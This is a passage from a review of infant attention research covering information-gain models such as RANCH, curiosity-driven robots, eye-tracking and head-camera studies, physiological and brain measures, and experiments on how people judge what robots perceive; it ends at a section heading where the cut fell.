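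The finding also seems at odds with violation-of-expectation experiments, in which improbable events hold infants' attention. The two results may be compatible, because a missing toy is unusual but not impossible, and Kidd and colleagues measured whether infants looked away during a stream of events, not how long they looked at a single one. Still, surprisal alone would not have predicted that infants look away in one case and keep looking in the other.

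### What one more look is worth

Surprisal measures how improbable an event was, which is different from how much the learner learned from it. Information gain measures the change in the learner's beliefs, as the divergence between the beliefs after an observation and the beliefs before it:

information gain = Σ *P*after(*h*) × log₂ [*P*after(*h*) / *P*before(*h*)]

The sum runs over every hypothesis *h* that the learner considers, and becomes an integral if the hypotheses form a continuous range. This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero if the observation leaves the learner's beliefs unchanged.

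A learner cannot know how much information it will gain before it looks, but it can calculate the gain for each possible outcome and average these gains, weighted by probability. This average is the expected information gain. Under the corresponding rule, the learner keeps looking as long as it expects to gain more from the next observation than from looking elsewhere.

A learner watching the toy box might start with a uniform prior, which treats every probability of the toy appearing, from 0 to 1, as equally plausible. If the toy then appears *n* times in a row, the learner's probability that it will appear again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

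Suppose the toy has appeared four times. The probability that it will appear again is 5/6, and seeing it would shift the learner's beliefs by 0.023 bits. The probability that it will be missing is 1/6, and its absence would shift them by 0.493 bits. The expected gain is 5/6 × 0.023 + 1/6 × 0.493, or about 0.101 bits. Most of this comes from the unlikely outcome, so the learner is watching mainly in case the toy fails to appear.

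| Appearances in a row so far | Surprisal if the toy appears again (bits) | Surprisal if it is missing (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 2.00 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 2.81 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.06 |

If looking elsewhere is worth 0.1 bits, the learner watches the fifth appearance, which is worth 0.101 bits, but looks away before the sixth, which would be worth only 0.087. In a duller room, where looking elsewhere is worth 0.05 bits, the same learner would still be watching after the eighth. So under this rule, the length of a look depends on the surroundings as well as the item and what the learner knows.

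### From pictures to looking times

Because the learner in this example sees each outcome perfectly, it would have no reason to look at an unchanging picture for more than an instant, although infants do so for many seconds. Cao, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *Habituation Reflects Optimal Exploration Over Noisy Perceptual Samples*, dealt with this by making perception noisy, so that one glimpse is never quite enough. They call their model RANCH, for "rational action, noisy choice for habituation". Raz, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults*, enabled it to work from the same images that people see.

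Each image first goes through ResNet-50, a neural network already trained to classify photographs. The researchers reduce the network's output to three numbers, which place the image in a space where similar images lie close together. The model receives only a series of noisy samples, each equal to the image's position plus random noise. It treats the images as examples of a single concept with an unknown centre *µ* and spread *σ*, and after every sample it updates its probability distributions for both by Bayes' rule.

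Before taking another sample, the model calculates the expected information gain (EIG) and compares it with a constant that stands for whatever else there is to look at:

probability of continuing = e^EIG(next sample) / (e^EIG(next sample) + e^EIG(elsewhere))

This rule makes one choice more likely than the other without setting a strict cut-off. If the toy-box learner used it, with 0.1 bits for looking elsewhere, its chance of continuing to look would fall only from 54% at the start to 49% after eight appearances. The number of samples RANCH takes represents looking time, and the researchers fit a straight line to convert samples into seconds.

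The researchers tested the model on 103 infants aged 7 to 10 months, whom they observed over Zoom. Curtains on the screen opened, an animated animal moved about for three seconds, and the curtains closed. After zero to nine of these showings, either the same animal or a different one appeared, and the infant could look for as long as it liked. Every infant went through six rounds with three different amounts of exposure, so the researchers could compare the same infant's behavior across those amounts. In a similar experiment, 470 adults watched animals online and pressed a key when they wanted to move on.

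Infants and adults both looked less as an animal became familiar. After eight or nine showings, infants looked longer at a new animal than at the old one. The RANCH model reproduced these patterns when the researchers fitted it to part of the data and tested it on the rest. Removing either the noise or the learning from the model made it perform poorly. The model fitted the infant data better with a prior for high perceptual noise, and the adult data better with a prior for low noise.

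Neither group showed a familiarity preference at any amount of exposure. Raz and colleagues (2023) found the same in 64 preschoolers, who looked about 50% longer at a new creature than at a repeated one after a single showing. The 66 infants in that paper are among the 103, so they are not separate evidence. One showing gave infants three seconds with the animal, less than the shortest exposure in ManyBabies 5, so probably not all of them had finished encoding it. A weak familiarity preference could still have gone undetected in a sample of this size. The researchers had also switched to more appealing animals after earlier pictures produced neither reliable habituation nor any reliable preference, so the results come from pictures that suited the method.

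A reviewer for the journal eLife pointed out that seeing the same animal repeatedly offers little to learn, and that infants might prefer the familiar when they hear, for example, a stream of made-up words. In response, Raz and colleagues restricted their claims and their paper's title to visual habituation. The revised version appeared in September 2025. eLife's editors called its evidence that expected information gain predicts looking "compelling".

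In a harder test, RANCH had to predict looking times in an experiment it had not been fitted to. The researchers showed 123 infants an animal eight or nine times, then showed them the same animal again, the same animal facing the other way, a different animal, two copies of the original, or a fruit or vegetable. Compared with the familiar animal, infants looked roughly 40% longer at the fruit or vegetable and at the pair, and about 20% longer at the different animal, though the 20% difference was only marginally significant. Turning the animal round made no reliable difference. RANCH predicted the new looking times fairly well, with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) of 0.66 for infants and 0.72 for 468 adults in a similar experiment. Its settings were unchanged from the first experiment, but the researchers had to compress the image positions more strongly to fit them into the model's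 calculations.

The model treated a different animal as a bigger change than a second copy of the same animal, while infants did the opposite. Raz and colleagues suggest that infants respond to number itself, which a model built for single objects cannot represent.

### Curious robots and unlearnable noise

Engineers who build self-directed robots need a rule of this kind to make the robot explore. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, explain why an obvious choice, rewarding the robot for prediction errors, fails outside tidy environments. The robot seeks out whatever it predicts worst, which may be something it can never predict, such as white noise. It may also discover that running fast into a wall makes it bounce in a different direction each time. The bounce obeys the laws of physics, but the robot cannot measure its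 own body and the wall precisely enough to predict it. Its errors stay high, so its reward does too, and it keeps hitting the wall.

The toy box illustrates the same problem. Suppose the toy appears at random half of the time, and a learner has seen it in 50 of 100 openings. The next event still has a surprisal of 1 bit, as it did at the beginning, but the expected information gain has fallen from 0.28 bits to 0.007. A learner that seeks information would have left long before, but one that seeks surprise would stay. So would one that prefers moderate surprise, because 1 bit is close to the 1.25 bits that infants favoured. Kidd and colleagues do not claim that surprisal is the only influence on attention, so this example is an objection only to applying their rule literally.

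Oudeyer and colleagues instead reward the robot for learning progress, which they measure as its average error a little while ago minus its average error now. The robot gets no reward for noise, where its error stays high, or for a task it has mastered, where its error stays low.

This measure can show false progress when the robot can do several things. Suppose its average error is 0.8 when it tries to grasp objects and 0.2 when it looks around. By switching from grasping to looking, it would appear to have made progress of 0.6 without learning anything. Oudeyer and colleagues avoided this by comparing errors only within the same kind of situation. The robot starts with a single category for all its experience. When a category holds too many experiences, the program splits it in two so that the outcomes within each part are as alike as possible. Each category has its own predictor and its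 own list of errors. The program typically averages about 25 errors and compares the result with the average from 15 predictions earlier. The robot then chooses the action it expects to bring the most progress.

This was tested on a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, placed on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, bite and bash. Its sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot was not given the information that biting works only on the bitable toy, or that it had to face a toy to detect it swinging.

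In one run, the robot acted at random and then spent a while just looking around. Next it tried biting in all directions, then bashing without looking anywhere in particular. It went back to looking, this time around one of the toys. Then it began biting the bitable toy, often successfully, and finally it bashed the bashable one, though nobody had rewarded it for biting or bashing anything.

A single run took most of a day, so the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. The robot reached a period of frequent successful biting in every run, and a similar period of bashing in 78% of them. Only 34% of runs followed the full sequence, in which the robot looked around first and attempted each skill clumsily before doing it competently. The stages therefore tended to come in this order, but some runs departed from it considerably.

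In this simple setting, the robot had three yes-or-no sensors, and everything came to rest before its next action. People walking past could set off the motion sensor, which added some real noise. Someone who saw only a burst of biting could not have told whether the robot's errors were falling or it had a built-in preference for biting.

### One curve, several explanations

The four accounts make different predictions about a simple display:

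| Account | Looking at the familiar item as exposure grows | Compared with a new item | A toy that appears at random half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter and Ames | Declines once encoding is complete | Familiar item preferred first, new item later | No definite prediction |
| Middling surprise (Kidd and colleagues) | Depends on the starting surprisal, then declines | Either may be preferred | Looking continues |
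| Learning progress (Oudeyer and colleagues) | Declines when errors stop falling, and may rise first | Depends on which one the learner is improving at faster | Looking stops |
| Expected information gain, as in RANCH | Declines steadily | New item preferred throughout | Looking stops |

In many habituation experiments, however, researchers mainly see looking decline as an item repeats. All four accounts allow for that, so the decline may do little to distinguish them. For the toy-box learner, surprisal and expected information gain have a correlation of 0.99 over the first nine appearances of the toy. If researchers can stretch and shift each curve to match seconds of looking, as they do with RANCH's samples, the two are almost impossible to tell apart.

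Raz and colleagues compared three rules inside RANCH, keeping the rest of the model the same. Surprisal fitted both infants' and adults' looking worse than expected information gain did, mostly because it mispredicted looking at familiar animals. But the information gained from the latest sample fitted about as well as the information expected from the next one. The researchers call the gain from the latest sample a form of learning progress, although it differs from the robot's measure because a single misleading event can greatly change a learner's beliefs while making its predictions worse. The data therefore do not show whether infants look ahead to what they might learn or respond to what they have just learned.

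No direct comparison has shown that RANCH outperforms the older accounts. Raz and colleagues tried to build a version of the middling-surprise model that could work from images, but gave up because they would have had to choose too many of its features themselves, including the exact shape of the curve. They considered Hunter and Ames's account too vague to program. They also found that RANCH fitted about equally well across a wide range of starting beliefs. This makes the fit less likely to be a fluke of one setting, but it also means that researchers can infer little from looking times about which beliefs infants start with.

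If ManyBabies 5 finds that infants prefer familiar pictures at first, this will count against the current version of RANCH but not against the general idea that infants look to gain information. Raz and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a model by Karni and colleagues in which a learner also considers how often it will need the information. An item that has already appeared may well appear again, so it can be worth studying before a new one. That model predicts a familiarity preference followed by a novelty preference, as Hunter and Ames did.

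## Recordings of infants' gaze, view and bodily responses

Models such as RANCH calculate what an infant could have learned from the events on a screen, assuming that the infant saw them. Researchers can check this assumption by measuring where the infant's eyes point, filming the scene from a camera on the infant's forehead, and tracking changes in the pupils, heart and brain. Much of this can be done while the infant plays or looks around freely, without a staged series of trials, though being in a brain scanner is more demanding for an infant than watching a screen.

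### Where the eyes point

An eye tracker shines infrared light at the eye and films its reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface. As the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to the reflection, and software uses this movement to calculate where on the screen the infant is looking. Eyes differ, so the experimenter has to calibrate the tracker for each infant. Wang, Bolhuis and colleagues (2012), in *Infants in Control*, showed infants a ball that made a sound and shrank to a point, in three places in turn. An observer pressed a key when the infant seemed to be looking at the ball, so the tracker's accuracy depended partly on the observer's judgment.

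Wang and colleagues excluded infants whose average error exceeded 1.5 degrees, or about 1.5 cm on a screen 60 cm away. With an error of that size, researchers can tell that an infant looked at a cup 8 cm wide, unless the recorded point is near the edge, but not that the infant looked at a handle 1 cm wide. *An Examination of Recording Accuracy and Precision From Eye Tracking Data* warns that the problem is worst in natural scenes, where the areas of interest may be small or next to each other.

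Systematic errors in recorded gaze do not cancel out over many looks, as random errors tend to. *Offline Calibration for Infant Gaze and Head Tracking* found that the recorded gaze lay above and to the right of the true target for the vast majority of infants, an error that calibration at the start of a session may miss. If two cups stood side by side, this error would shift some looks from the left cup to the right one, so even a large sample of infants could show a false preference for the right cup. The researchers recommend measuring each infant's error and correcting the recording afterwards.

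An eye tracker also records the order of looks, which an observer pressing a button cannot do. Schlesinger and Amso (2013), in *Image free-viewing as intrinsically-motivated exploration*, tracked the gaze of ten 9-month-olds and ten adults as they looked at 16 photographs. They cut out the patch at each gaze point and trained neural networks to predict the next patch in the sequence. They rewarded an artificial agent for choosing the sequences on which prediction errors were lowest or, in a second simulation, fell fastest. In both simulations, the agent preferred the infants' sequences to those of the adults and of three artificial viewers, one of which looked at random. This fits the idea that infants look in ways that help them learn, but patches close together tend to look alike, so the preference may partly reflect how far the infants' eyes moved.

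### The view from the forehead

In *Active Information Selection*, Yu, Smith and colleagues (2009) fitted 15 toddlers aged 19 to 23 months with a small camera on a headband. Each toddler sat at a table with a parent and played with three toys at a time, for a total of 56 one-minute trials. The room and clothes were white, so software could find the toys in each frame and measure how much of the picture they filled.

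All three toys were on the table throughout, but the camera's view included all three less than 20% of the time. In more than 60% of frames, one toy filled at least 3% of the picture and looked larger than the other two combined. By a slightly stricter definition, the dominant toy changed about 13 times a minute.

The toddlers mostly brought this about with their own hands. When a toy filled at least a tenth of the picture, the child was holding it more than 70% of the time and the parent less than 20%. About seven seconds before the toy reached that size, the child became more likely than the parent to be holding it. An observer watching the child's hands would therefore have had some warning of which toy was about to look large to the child.

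In *Not your mother's view*, Smith, Yu and Pereira put cameras on ten toddlers and their parents. One toy appeared at least twice as large as the others combined in 30% of the toddlers' frames but only 8% of the parents'. Half the parents sat on the floor, which put their eyes at about the child's distance from the table, but this made no difference. The researchers suggest that arm length matters. The toddlers' arms averaged 23 cm and the parents' 50 cm, so anything a toddler holds is close to its face and tends to hide the other toys.

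A head camera does not turn with the eyes, and these cameras covered only 70 degrees of a visual field of about 180. Yoshida and Smith found that the camera's view matched separately coded gaze directions in 90% of frames. *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers’ Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception* summarises later studies with head-mounted eye trackers, which found that 80% of young children's gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture. But at 43 cm, the toddlers' average distance from the middle of the table, 20 degrees either way covers a strip about 31 cm wide, which has room for more than one toy. The camera therefore shows what was in front of the child's face, but the observer also needs an eye tracker to find out which toy the child looked at.

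In *Controlling the input*, Mendez, Yu and Smith (2023) gave 45 infants of about 14 months a head camera and an eye tracker, and 30 of them also wore a working motion sensor. The toys all had the same volume, so differences in their size on camera came from the infant's position and from one toy hiding another. When infants looked at a toy for a long time, they moved their heads so that it appeared larger than the other toys, then held them steady. The toy lost this size advantage as the look ended.

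A saliency map computed from head-camera video may correctly predict that an infant will look at the largest toy in view, but the infant may have made that toy the largest because they were already interested in it.

### What the parent contributes

Parents also affect what infants attend to. It is hard to tell from someone's eyes which of several nearby toys they are looking at. Yu and Smith (2013), in *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, found that one-year-olds and their parents can coordinate their attention through hands instead, because people's eyes and hands tend to go to the same object.

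In *The Social Origins of Sustained Attention in One-Year-Old Human Infants*, Yu and Smith (2016) asked whether a parent's interest prolongs the infant's. Thirty-six parents and their infants, aged 11 to 13 months, wore eye trackers while they played with three toys. The researchers counted an unbroken look of at least three seconds as sustained attention. Parents joined about 65% of the infants' sustained looks. The looks they joined lasted 5.3 seconds on average, compared with 4.4 seconds for the others.

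A long look also gives the parent more time to join, which could explain the difference. If it did, the looks that parents joined late should have been longer than those they joined early, but Yu and Smith found no significant difference (5.2 and 4.9 seconds). They also found that infants kept looking at the toy for 2.1 seconds after a long period of shared attention ended and for 1.0 second after a short one.

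An especially interesting toy could still have held the attention of both parent and infant. Parents also tend to handle and talk about a toy they are looking at, and the handling or the talk could have kept the infant interested. Yu and Smith describe their results as correlational and propose an experiment in which researchers tell parents when to follow the infant's attention.

### Looks that anticipate, and looks to a parent

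In a gaze-contingent experiment, the infant's gaze changes the display. Wang and colleagues showed a red disc to 24 infants aged 6 months and 6 aged 8 months. Whenever an infant looked at the disc, a sound played 0.6 seconds later and a picture of an animal appeared beside it for 1.5 seconds. An infant who has learned this may look towards the picture's location before the picture appears.

Eye movements take time to prepare, so the researchers counted a gaze shift as anticipatory if it began before the picture appeared or within 200 milliseconds afterwards. By this standard, 48% of shifts were anticipatory. Infants took 277 milliseconds on average after their first look at the disc and were much faster by the third.

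The true share of anticipatory shifts is probably lower than 48%. Wang and colleagues also fitted three overlapping clusters to the reaction times. One, with 53% of the shifts, centred on 230 milliseconds after the picture appeared, as expected of infants who were simply reacting to it. Another, with 14%, centred on 204 milliseconds before it appeared. The remaining 33% were widely scattered. If the published spreads are standard deviations, about a third of the first cluster and almost half of the scattered shifts would also fall on the anticipatory side of the cut-off. Only about three in ten of the shifts counted as anticipatory would then belong to the early cluster.

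The infant's eyes were still on the disc when the picture of the animal appeared, and they began moving towards it about a quarter of a second later. The infant must have processed at least the picture's location before fixating it, so processing does not require fixation.

In a second experiment, the screen showed two identical discs, but only one produced a picture when the infant looked at it. The 33 infants who completed the experiment looked from the picture to the working disc and back more often than they did with the other disc, though the difference only just reached significance. Of 25 adults who received no instructions, only nine worked out what the discs did. Wang and colleagues speculate that adults have learned that looking at things does not change those things. The infants may have understood that they were producing the pictures, or only that pictures tend to appear after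 a look at that disc.

Infants' anticipation and looking time can indicate different expectations. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports this result for infants who watched a figure disappear behind a disc on its way to one of two objects. The researchers measured where the infants expected the figure to reappear and how long they looked afterwards.

Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, counted how often infants turned to their parent. Twenty 6-month-olds habituated to a hand placing a toy, such as a hedgehog, behind a screen, which then came down to reveal it. Ten then saw the hand bring a snail and the screen reveal it. The other ten saw the hand bring the hedgehog, but the screen revealed the snail. Both groups looked longer at the stage than before. Only infants who saw the impossible switch looked at their parent significantly more often,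 1.9 times on average compared with 0.4 at the end of habituation.

Dunn and Bremner conclude that looks to the parent can distinguish a violated expectation from novelty when looking time cannot. But the first group had already seen the snail in the hand, while the second group saw it for the first time when the screen came down. The snail was therefore newer to the second group when the researchers began counting, so novelty may explain part of the difference.

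### Bodily signals

A bodily signal can change while the eyes stay still, but things other than attention can also change it. The delays below are rough and vary with age and task.

| Signal | What it responds to | Delay after an event |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Light above all, but also arousal, mental effort and surprise | Begins within about half a second and peaks after a second or two |
| Heart rate | Slows during engaged attention, but also changes with movement and distress | A few seconds |
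| Electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) | Many nerve cells active together, but also eye and muscle movements | Almost none |
| Blood oxygen measured with light through the skull (fNIRS) | Activity near the surface of the brain | Peaks after several seconds |
| Blood oxygen measured in a scanner (fMRI) | Activity throughout the brain, but head movement distorts it | Peaks after several seconds |

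### Pupils

Researchers have hoped that pupils would reveal surprise more directly than looking time does. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* reports a preregistered test with 21 infants aged 9 to 10 months. The infants saw expected and unexpected events involving people's actions, number, whether objects are solid, and whether objects hold together. Their pupils did not respond differently to expected and unexpected outcomes in any of the four. The researchers then repeated the analysis with many other reasonable methods, and very few gave a significant result.

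They did not rule out an effect, because their data differed slightly from randomly shuffled data. The sample of 21 infants was also small. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, close to what Kunin and colleagues estimated for looking times, a study of that size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The result agrees with the earlier pupil experiment on hidden objects, which found no effect at 10 months.

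Pupil size is also hard to interpret in individual infants. In *Gazing Into Language Development*, Gerbrand, Wengman and Forssman (2025) tested word recognition in 70 Swedish children with two tasks. In the looking task, a voice named one of two pictures, and the researchers measured whether the child looked longer at a picture when it was named than when the other one was. In the pupil task, the parent said a word before a picture appeared, and the researchers expected a child who knew the word to have larger pupils if the picture did not match it.

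Children's scores on the looking task were stable across sessions between 10 and 18 months. Their scores on the pupil task were not stable between 10 and 11.5 months and were sometimes related to vocabulary in an unexpected direction. Gerbrand and colleagues suggest that the pupil task may reflect different mental processes as children develop. A larger pupil response therefore does not necessarily mean that a child knows more words.

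### Heart rate

*Heart rate-defined sustained attention in infants at risk for autism* reports that infants often keep looking at something after they stop processing it. Richards and colleagues divided a look into three phases. The infant first orients to the item, then the infant's heart rate drops and stays low during sustained attention, and finally attention ends, sometimes before the infant looks away. While their heart rate is low, infants are harder to distract and do better on learning tasks.

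Researchers measure the slowing of the heart by timing the interval between beats. *Unpredictable caregiving is associated with disrupted neurophysiological measures of attention* compared 3-month-olds' average interval during sustained attention with their average over the five seconds before the first picture.

Suppose an infant looks at a picture of a cup for 12 seconds. Its heart rate slows from 150 to 140 beats a minute after two seconds and speeds up again after eight. At the tenth second, the experimenter changes the cup's colour. The eye tracker shows that the infant was looking straight at the cup, but the heart rate suggests that it was no longer paying attention and may have missed the change. In such a case, looking at something is not enough to process it. A slow heart rate also does not guarantee that the infant noticed the colour, because it shows that the infant is engaged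 but not with what.

### The brain

EEG can time a response to within milliseconds but can only roughly locate its source in the brain. Gerbrand and colleagues based their pupil task on an EEG experiment by Parise and Csibra, in which 9-month-olds heard a word and then saw a matching or mismatching picture. A mismatch increased the N400, a change in voltage that typically peaks about 400 milliseconds after something that does not fit, but only when the infant's own mother, rather than the experimenter, had said the word. A gaze recording that showed the infant looking at the picture would not have revealed this difference.

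Electrodes and light sensors on an awake infant's head cannot record activity deep in the brain, including in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. According to The Transmitter's *What infant fMRI is revealing about the developing mind*, Nick Turk-Browne's laboratory at Yale began scanning awake infants with fMRI for this reason.

In the laboratory's study *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants* (2025), 26 infants aged 4 months to 2 years saw new photographs while in the scanner. The researchers explain in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Episodic-like memory in infancy* that each photograph appeared again about a minute later, beside a new one of the same kind. The more active the hippocampus had been when an infant first saw a photograph, the longer the infant later looked at it, and this relationship was stronger in infants older than 12 months. Scientific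 American's *We Make Memories as Babies—So Why Do We Forget Them?* attributes this to babies' tendency to look longer at familiar things, but the experiments on habituation show that they often look longer at new ones. The link with earlier brain activity is therefore better evidence of memory than whether infants prefer the old or the new photograph.

A brain scan can also reveal a distinction that infants' looking does not. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned 130 awake 2-month-olds and got usable data from 101. The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including living things and small and large objects. The researchers compared the patterns of brain activity for every pair of pictures. If the brain groups living things together, pictures of two living things should produce more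 similar patterns than pictures of a living thing and an object.

The researchers measured how well the patterns in the ventral visual cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, matched this grouping. The correlation was 0.20 at 2 months, 0.55 at 9 months and 0.66 in adults. Looking experiments had not found sensitivity to the grouping in infants younger than about 10 months. The researchers adjusted for the pictures' size, elongation, colour and compactness, but living things may share other visual features, such as curved outlines.

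In the terms used for the cup robot, the 2-month-olds' brains encoded the distinction, but the scans do not show that the infants used it. The scans also cannot show what any one infant saw. When the researchers compared the patterns of different 2-month-olds in this region, the average correlations for pairs of pictures were all between −0.01 and 0.01. The grouping appeared only after the researchers averaged more than 14,000 comparisons.

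O'Doherty and colleagues kept data from an unusually large share of their infants. For the preregistered part of *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, researchers scanned 64 infants over 102 visits and got enough good data from only 17. The results may not hold for the infants left out, just as results from habituation studies may not hold for infants who never habituate.

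## Experiments on people who watch and teach robots

People who share a room with a robot can rarely measure its attention or inspect its program, so they judge what it has noticed from its appearance and movements and act on that judgment. For example, someone may keep walking across a moving robot's path because they assume it has detected them.

A perceptual belief is what a person or robot believes about its surroundings based on its senses. Thellman and Ziemke, in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, argue that people often cannot tell which perceptual beliefs a robot has, and that this makes robots hard to understand in a way that other people are not. We know roughly what another person can see from where they stand, but a robot may have eyes without cameras, or sensors that work where human eyes do not.

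### Guessing what a robot can see

In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) tested 155 people in four experiments, using a task that other researchers had developed for two-year-olds. Participants watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, facing two baskets. An experimenter put a ball in the left basket, pulled a curtain in front of the robot, and silently moved the ball to the right basket. Someone then asked the robot where the ball was, and it pointed with one of its arms.

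An eye tracker recorded viewers' glances, since people often glance at an arm just before they expect it to move. A glance at the left arm suggested that the viewer thought the robot had not seen the ball being moved and still believed it was in the left basket. In a practice trial, when the robot had a clear view of the ball, 20 of 22 glances went to the correct arm. So the glances reflected expectations, and viewers assumed the robot could see normally.

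Thirty participants saw a blackout curtain, and 11 of the 13 who glanced in time looked at the left arm, apparently because they assumed that the robot could not see through the curtain. Another 30 saw a transparent shower curtain. Only 4 of their 10 glances went to the left arm, so as a group they showed no clear expectation. But ten glances are enough to detect only a very strong preference. Thellman and Ziemke calculated that they would have needed at least 30 to detect a medium one.

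Across the whole study, only 38% of participants in an average test trial glanced at either arm before it moved. The rest may have had equally firm expectations that didn't show in their gaze, or no expectations at all.

The second experiment tested hearing. The curtain was opaque again, but the containers made distinctive sounds, so a person behind the curtain could have worked out where the ball had gone. All eight participants who glanced in time looked at the left arm. By the logic of the design, they thought the robot had not heard the ball move. However, Thellman and Ziemke interpret the same glances as showing that participants thought it had, and cite this as evidence that people strongly expect robots to perceive as humans do. Because the two readings contradict each other, the hearing experiment cannot support that conclusion.

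In the third experiment, the people who had seen the two silent curtains watched the robot for five trials. The robot always found the ball behind the opaque curtain and never found it behind the transparent one, which is the opposite of how a person would behave.

| Trial | Usable glances | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 26% |
| 2 | 22 | 64% |
| 3 | 26 | 73% |
| 4 | 20 | 75% |
| 5 | 26 | 69% |

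Most of the improvement came after participants had seen the robot point once. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people can "tune in" to a robot's unusual senses by watching it. This is possible, but the experimenter moved the ball to the other basket on every trial, so the robot also switched arms every time. Participants could have predicted correctly by expecting it to alternate, without forming any view about what it could see. A trial in which the ball stayed in place would have shown whether participants were doing this. The robot in the videos had no working vision, so "correct" meant only that a prediction matched what the video showed next.

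The fourth experiment tested whether it helps to tell people what a robot can perceive. Before each of three videos, 32 participants read a sentence about the robot's abilities, such as that it could see through things humans cannot. Another 33 read nothing. The informed group predicted correctly in 24 of 38 cases (63%) and the uninformed group in 16 of 36 (44%). The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.106), and Thellman and Ziemke suggest that verbal information may have limited value.

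Their data are too sparse to show that. If the information really raised correct predictions by 19 percentage points, an experiment with this many glances would detect the effect only slightly more than a third of the time. The results are consistent with anything from slight harm to an improvement of about 40 points. In the trial with the opaque curtain, the informed group did 42 points better (*p* = 0.020), but this difference would not remain significant after the usual correction for testing three trials separately.

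All four experiments used videos of a single model of robot, and most participants were in their twenties. Thellman and Ziemke expect the results to apply more widely, citing a review of false-belief experiments in which it made little difference whether the character was a puppet, a drawing or a real person. However, unlike a video viewer, someone standing next to a robot can test it by waving a hand in front of it or asking what it sees.

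*Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* reports six experiments in which people saw humans, human-like robots and an object indicate a direction. They worked out what a human was looking at or about to do faster than they did for a robot.

People can also attribute abilities to a robot that it probably lacks. Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) showed another 155 people a video of a humanoid robot tracking a ball under one of two cups. While the robot looked away, a person moved the ball to trick it. *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, by Thellman and de Graaf, reports that 19% of the participants attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. Robots generally keep track of objects and events, but few can represent what someone else intends. Those 19% were also less willing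 to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation. The study cannot show that one caused the other, because the researchers did not control which participants attributed this belief to the robot.

### What stands out in a demonstration

A teacher can guess what a learner has noticed and also influences what there is to notice. Nagai and Rohlfing cite Brand and colleagues, who coined the word "motionese" and found that parents showing new objects to infants changed their movements, stayed closer, and were more interactive and enthusiastic than they were with adults.

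Nagai and Rohlfing made their saliency maps of the cup-nesting videos with a model by Itti and colleagues. (Other saliency maps mark which parts of an image affect a neural network's output.) The model works through each frame of a video as follows:

1. It extracts five features: colour, intensity, the orientation of edges, flicker and motion. Some features have several channels. Colour, for example, has one for red against green and another for blue against yellow, and motion has one for each of four directions.
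2. It makes smaller, coarser copies of the image in each channel and subtracts a coarse copy from a finer one. The difference is large wherever a spot contrasts with its surroundings. Comparing copies at several scales allows the model to pick out both small and large objects.
3. It puts the resulting maps on a common scale, then strengthens those with only a few peaks and weakens those with many. In a picture of six vertical bars and one horizontal bar, all seven stand out by brightness, so the intensity map loses strength. Only the horizontal bar stands out by orientation, so that map gains strength and the horizontal bar becomes the most salient.
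4. It combines the scales into one map per feature, normalises these maps again and adds them together with equal weights. Nagai and Rohlfing kept the weights equal because choosing others would require knowledge of the task.
5. It selects every location whose saliency is more than 0.9 times the maximum in that frame.

The threshold depends on the most salient place in the frame, so a cup can become a target without changing at all. In this example with invented values, a parent's hand moves and then stops beside a cup:

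| | Colour | Intensity | Orientation | Flicker | Motion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, moving | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Hand, still | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Cup, still | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |

While the hand moves, the threshold is 0.9 × 2.8, or 2.52, and the cup's total is far below it. When the hand stops, the cup has the highest total, the threshold drops to 1.17, and the model selects only the cup. A parent who pauses therefore directs the model to the cups.

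Nagai and Rohlfing compared the demonstrations to infants with those to spouses in three periods: the two seconds before the task, the task itself (13 seconds on average), and the two seconds after.

During the task, the model attended to the parent's face significantly more often when the parent was showing an infant than when showing a spouse. With infants, parents would stop the cup in mid-air, or pause after placing it, to talk or smile. They also talked to their spouses, but their hands kept moving and drew the model's attention away from their faces. After the task, the model attended to the face more when the parents were with their spouses, because they went on talking about what they had done.

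The cups attracted the model's attention more often with infants before and after the task, but these differences were only statistical trends. However, before and during the demonstrations to infants, a significantly larger part of the cups' saliency came from their colour, brightness and edges rather than their movement. This would have given a learner a better chance of telling the cups apart.

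Nagai and Rohlfing found four significant differences across 15 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one. The order of the demonstrations is a bigger concern. Every parent showed the infant first and the spouse second, so practice might account for some of the pauses missing from the demonstrations to the spouse.

The model also doesn't follow a learner's gaze from place to place. Itti's original version temporarily suppresses places it has already selected, but Nagai and Rohlfing left this out because the salient things in their videos kept moving. To find out where infants looked and how parents reacted, researchers have to study both at once.

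### How parents respond to an infant's gaze

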